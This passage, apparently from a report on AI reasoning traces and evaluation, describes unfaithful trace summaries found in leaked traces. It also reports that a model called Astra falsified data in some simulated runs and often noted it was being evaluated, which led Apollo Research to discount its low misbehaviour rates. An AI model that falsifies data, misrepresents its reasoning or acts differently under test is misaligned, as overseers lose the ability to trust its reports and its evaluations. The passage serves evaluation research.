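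The leaks of 2026 let outsiders run a small version of that test. Panfilov and colleagues found many unfaithful summaries among the traces they decoded, including the one that presented an answer stated at the outset as the result of an orderly derivation. These cases show that a fluent summary can misrepresent the trace, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Full traces can also change what an evaluator concludes from good behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its traces on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that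 the model was safe. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have seen the 17 cases but had much less reason to doubt that evidence.

Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5, though it would have preferred a closer comparison.
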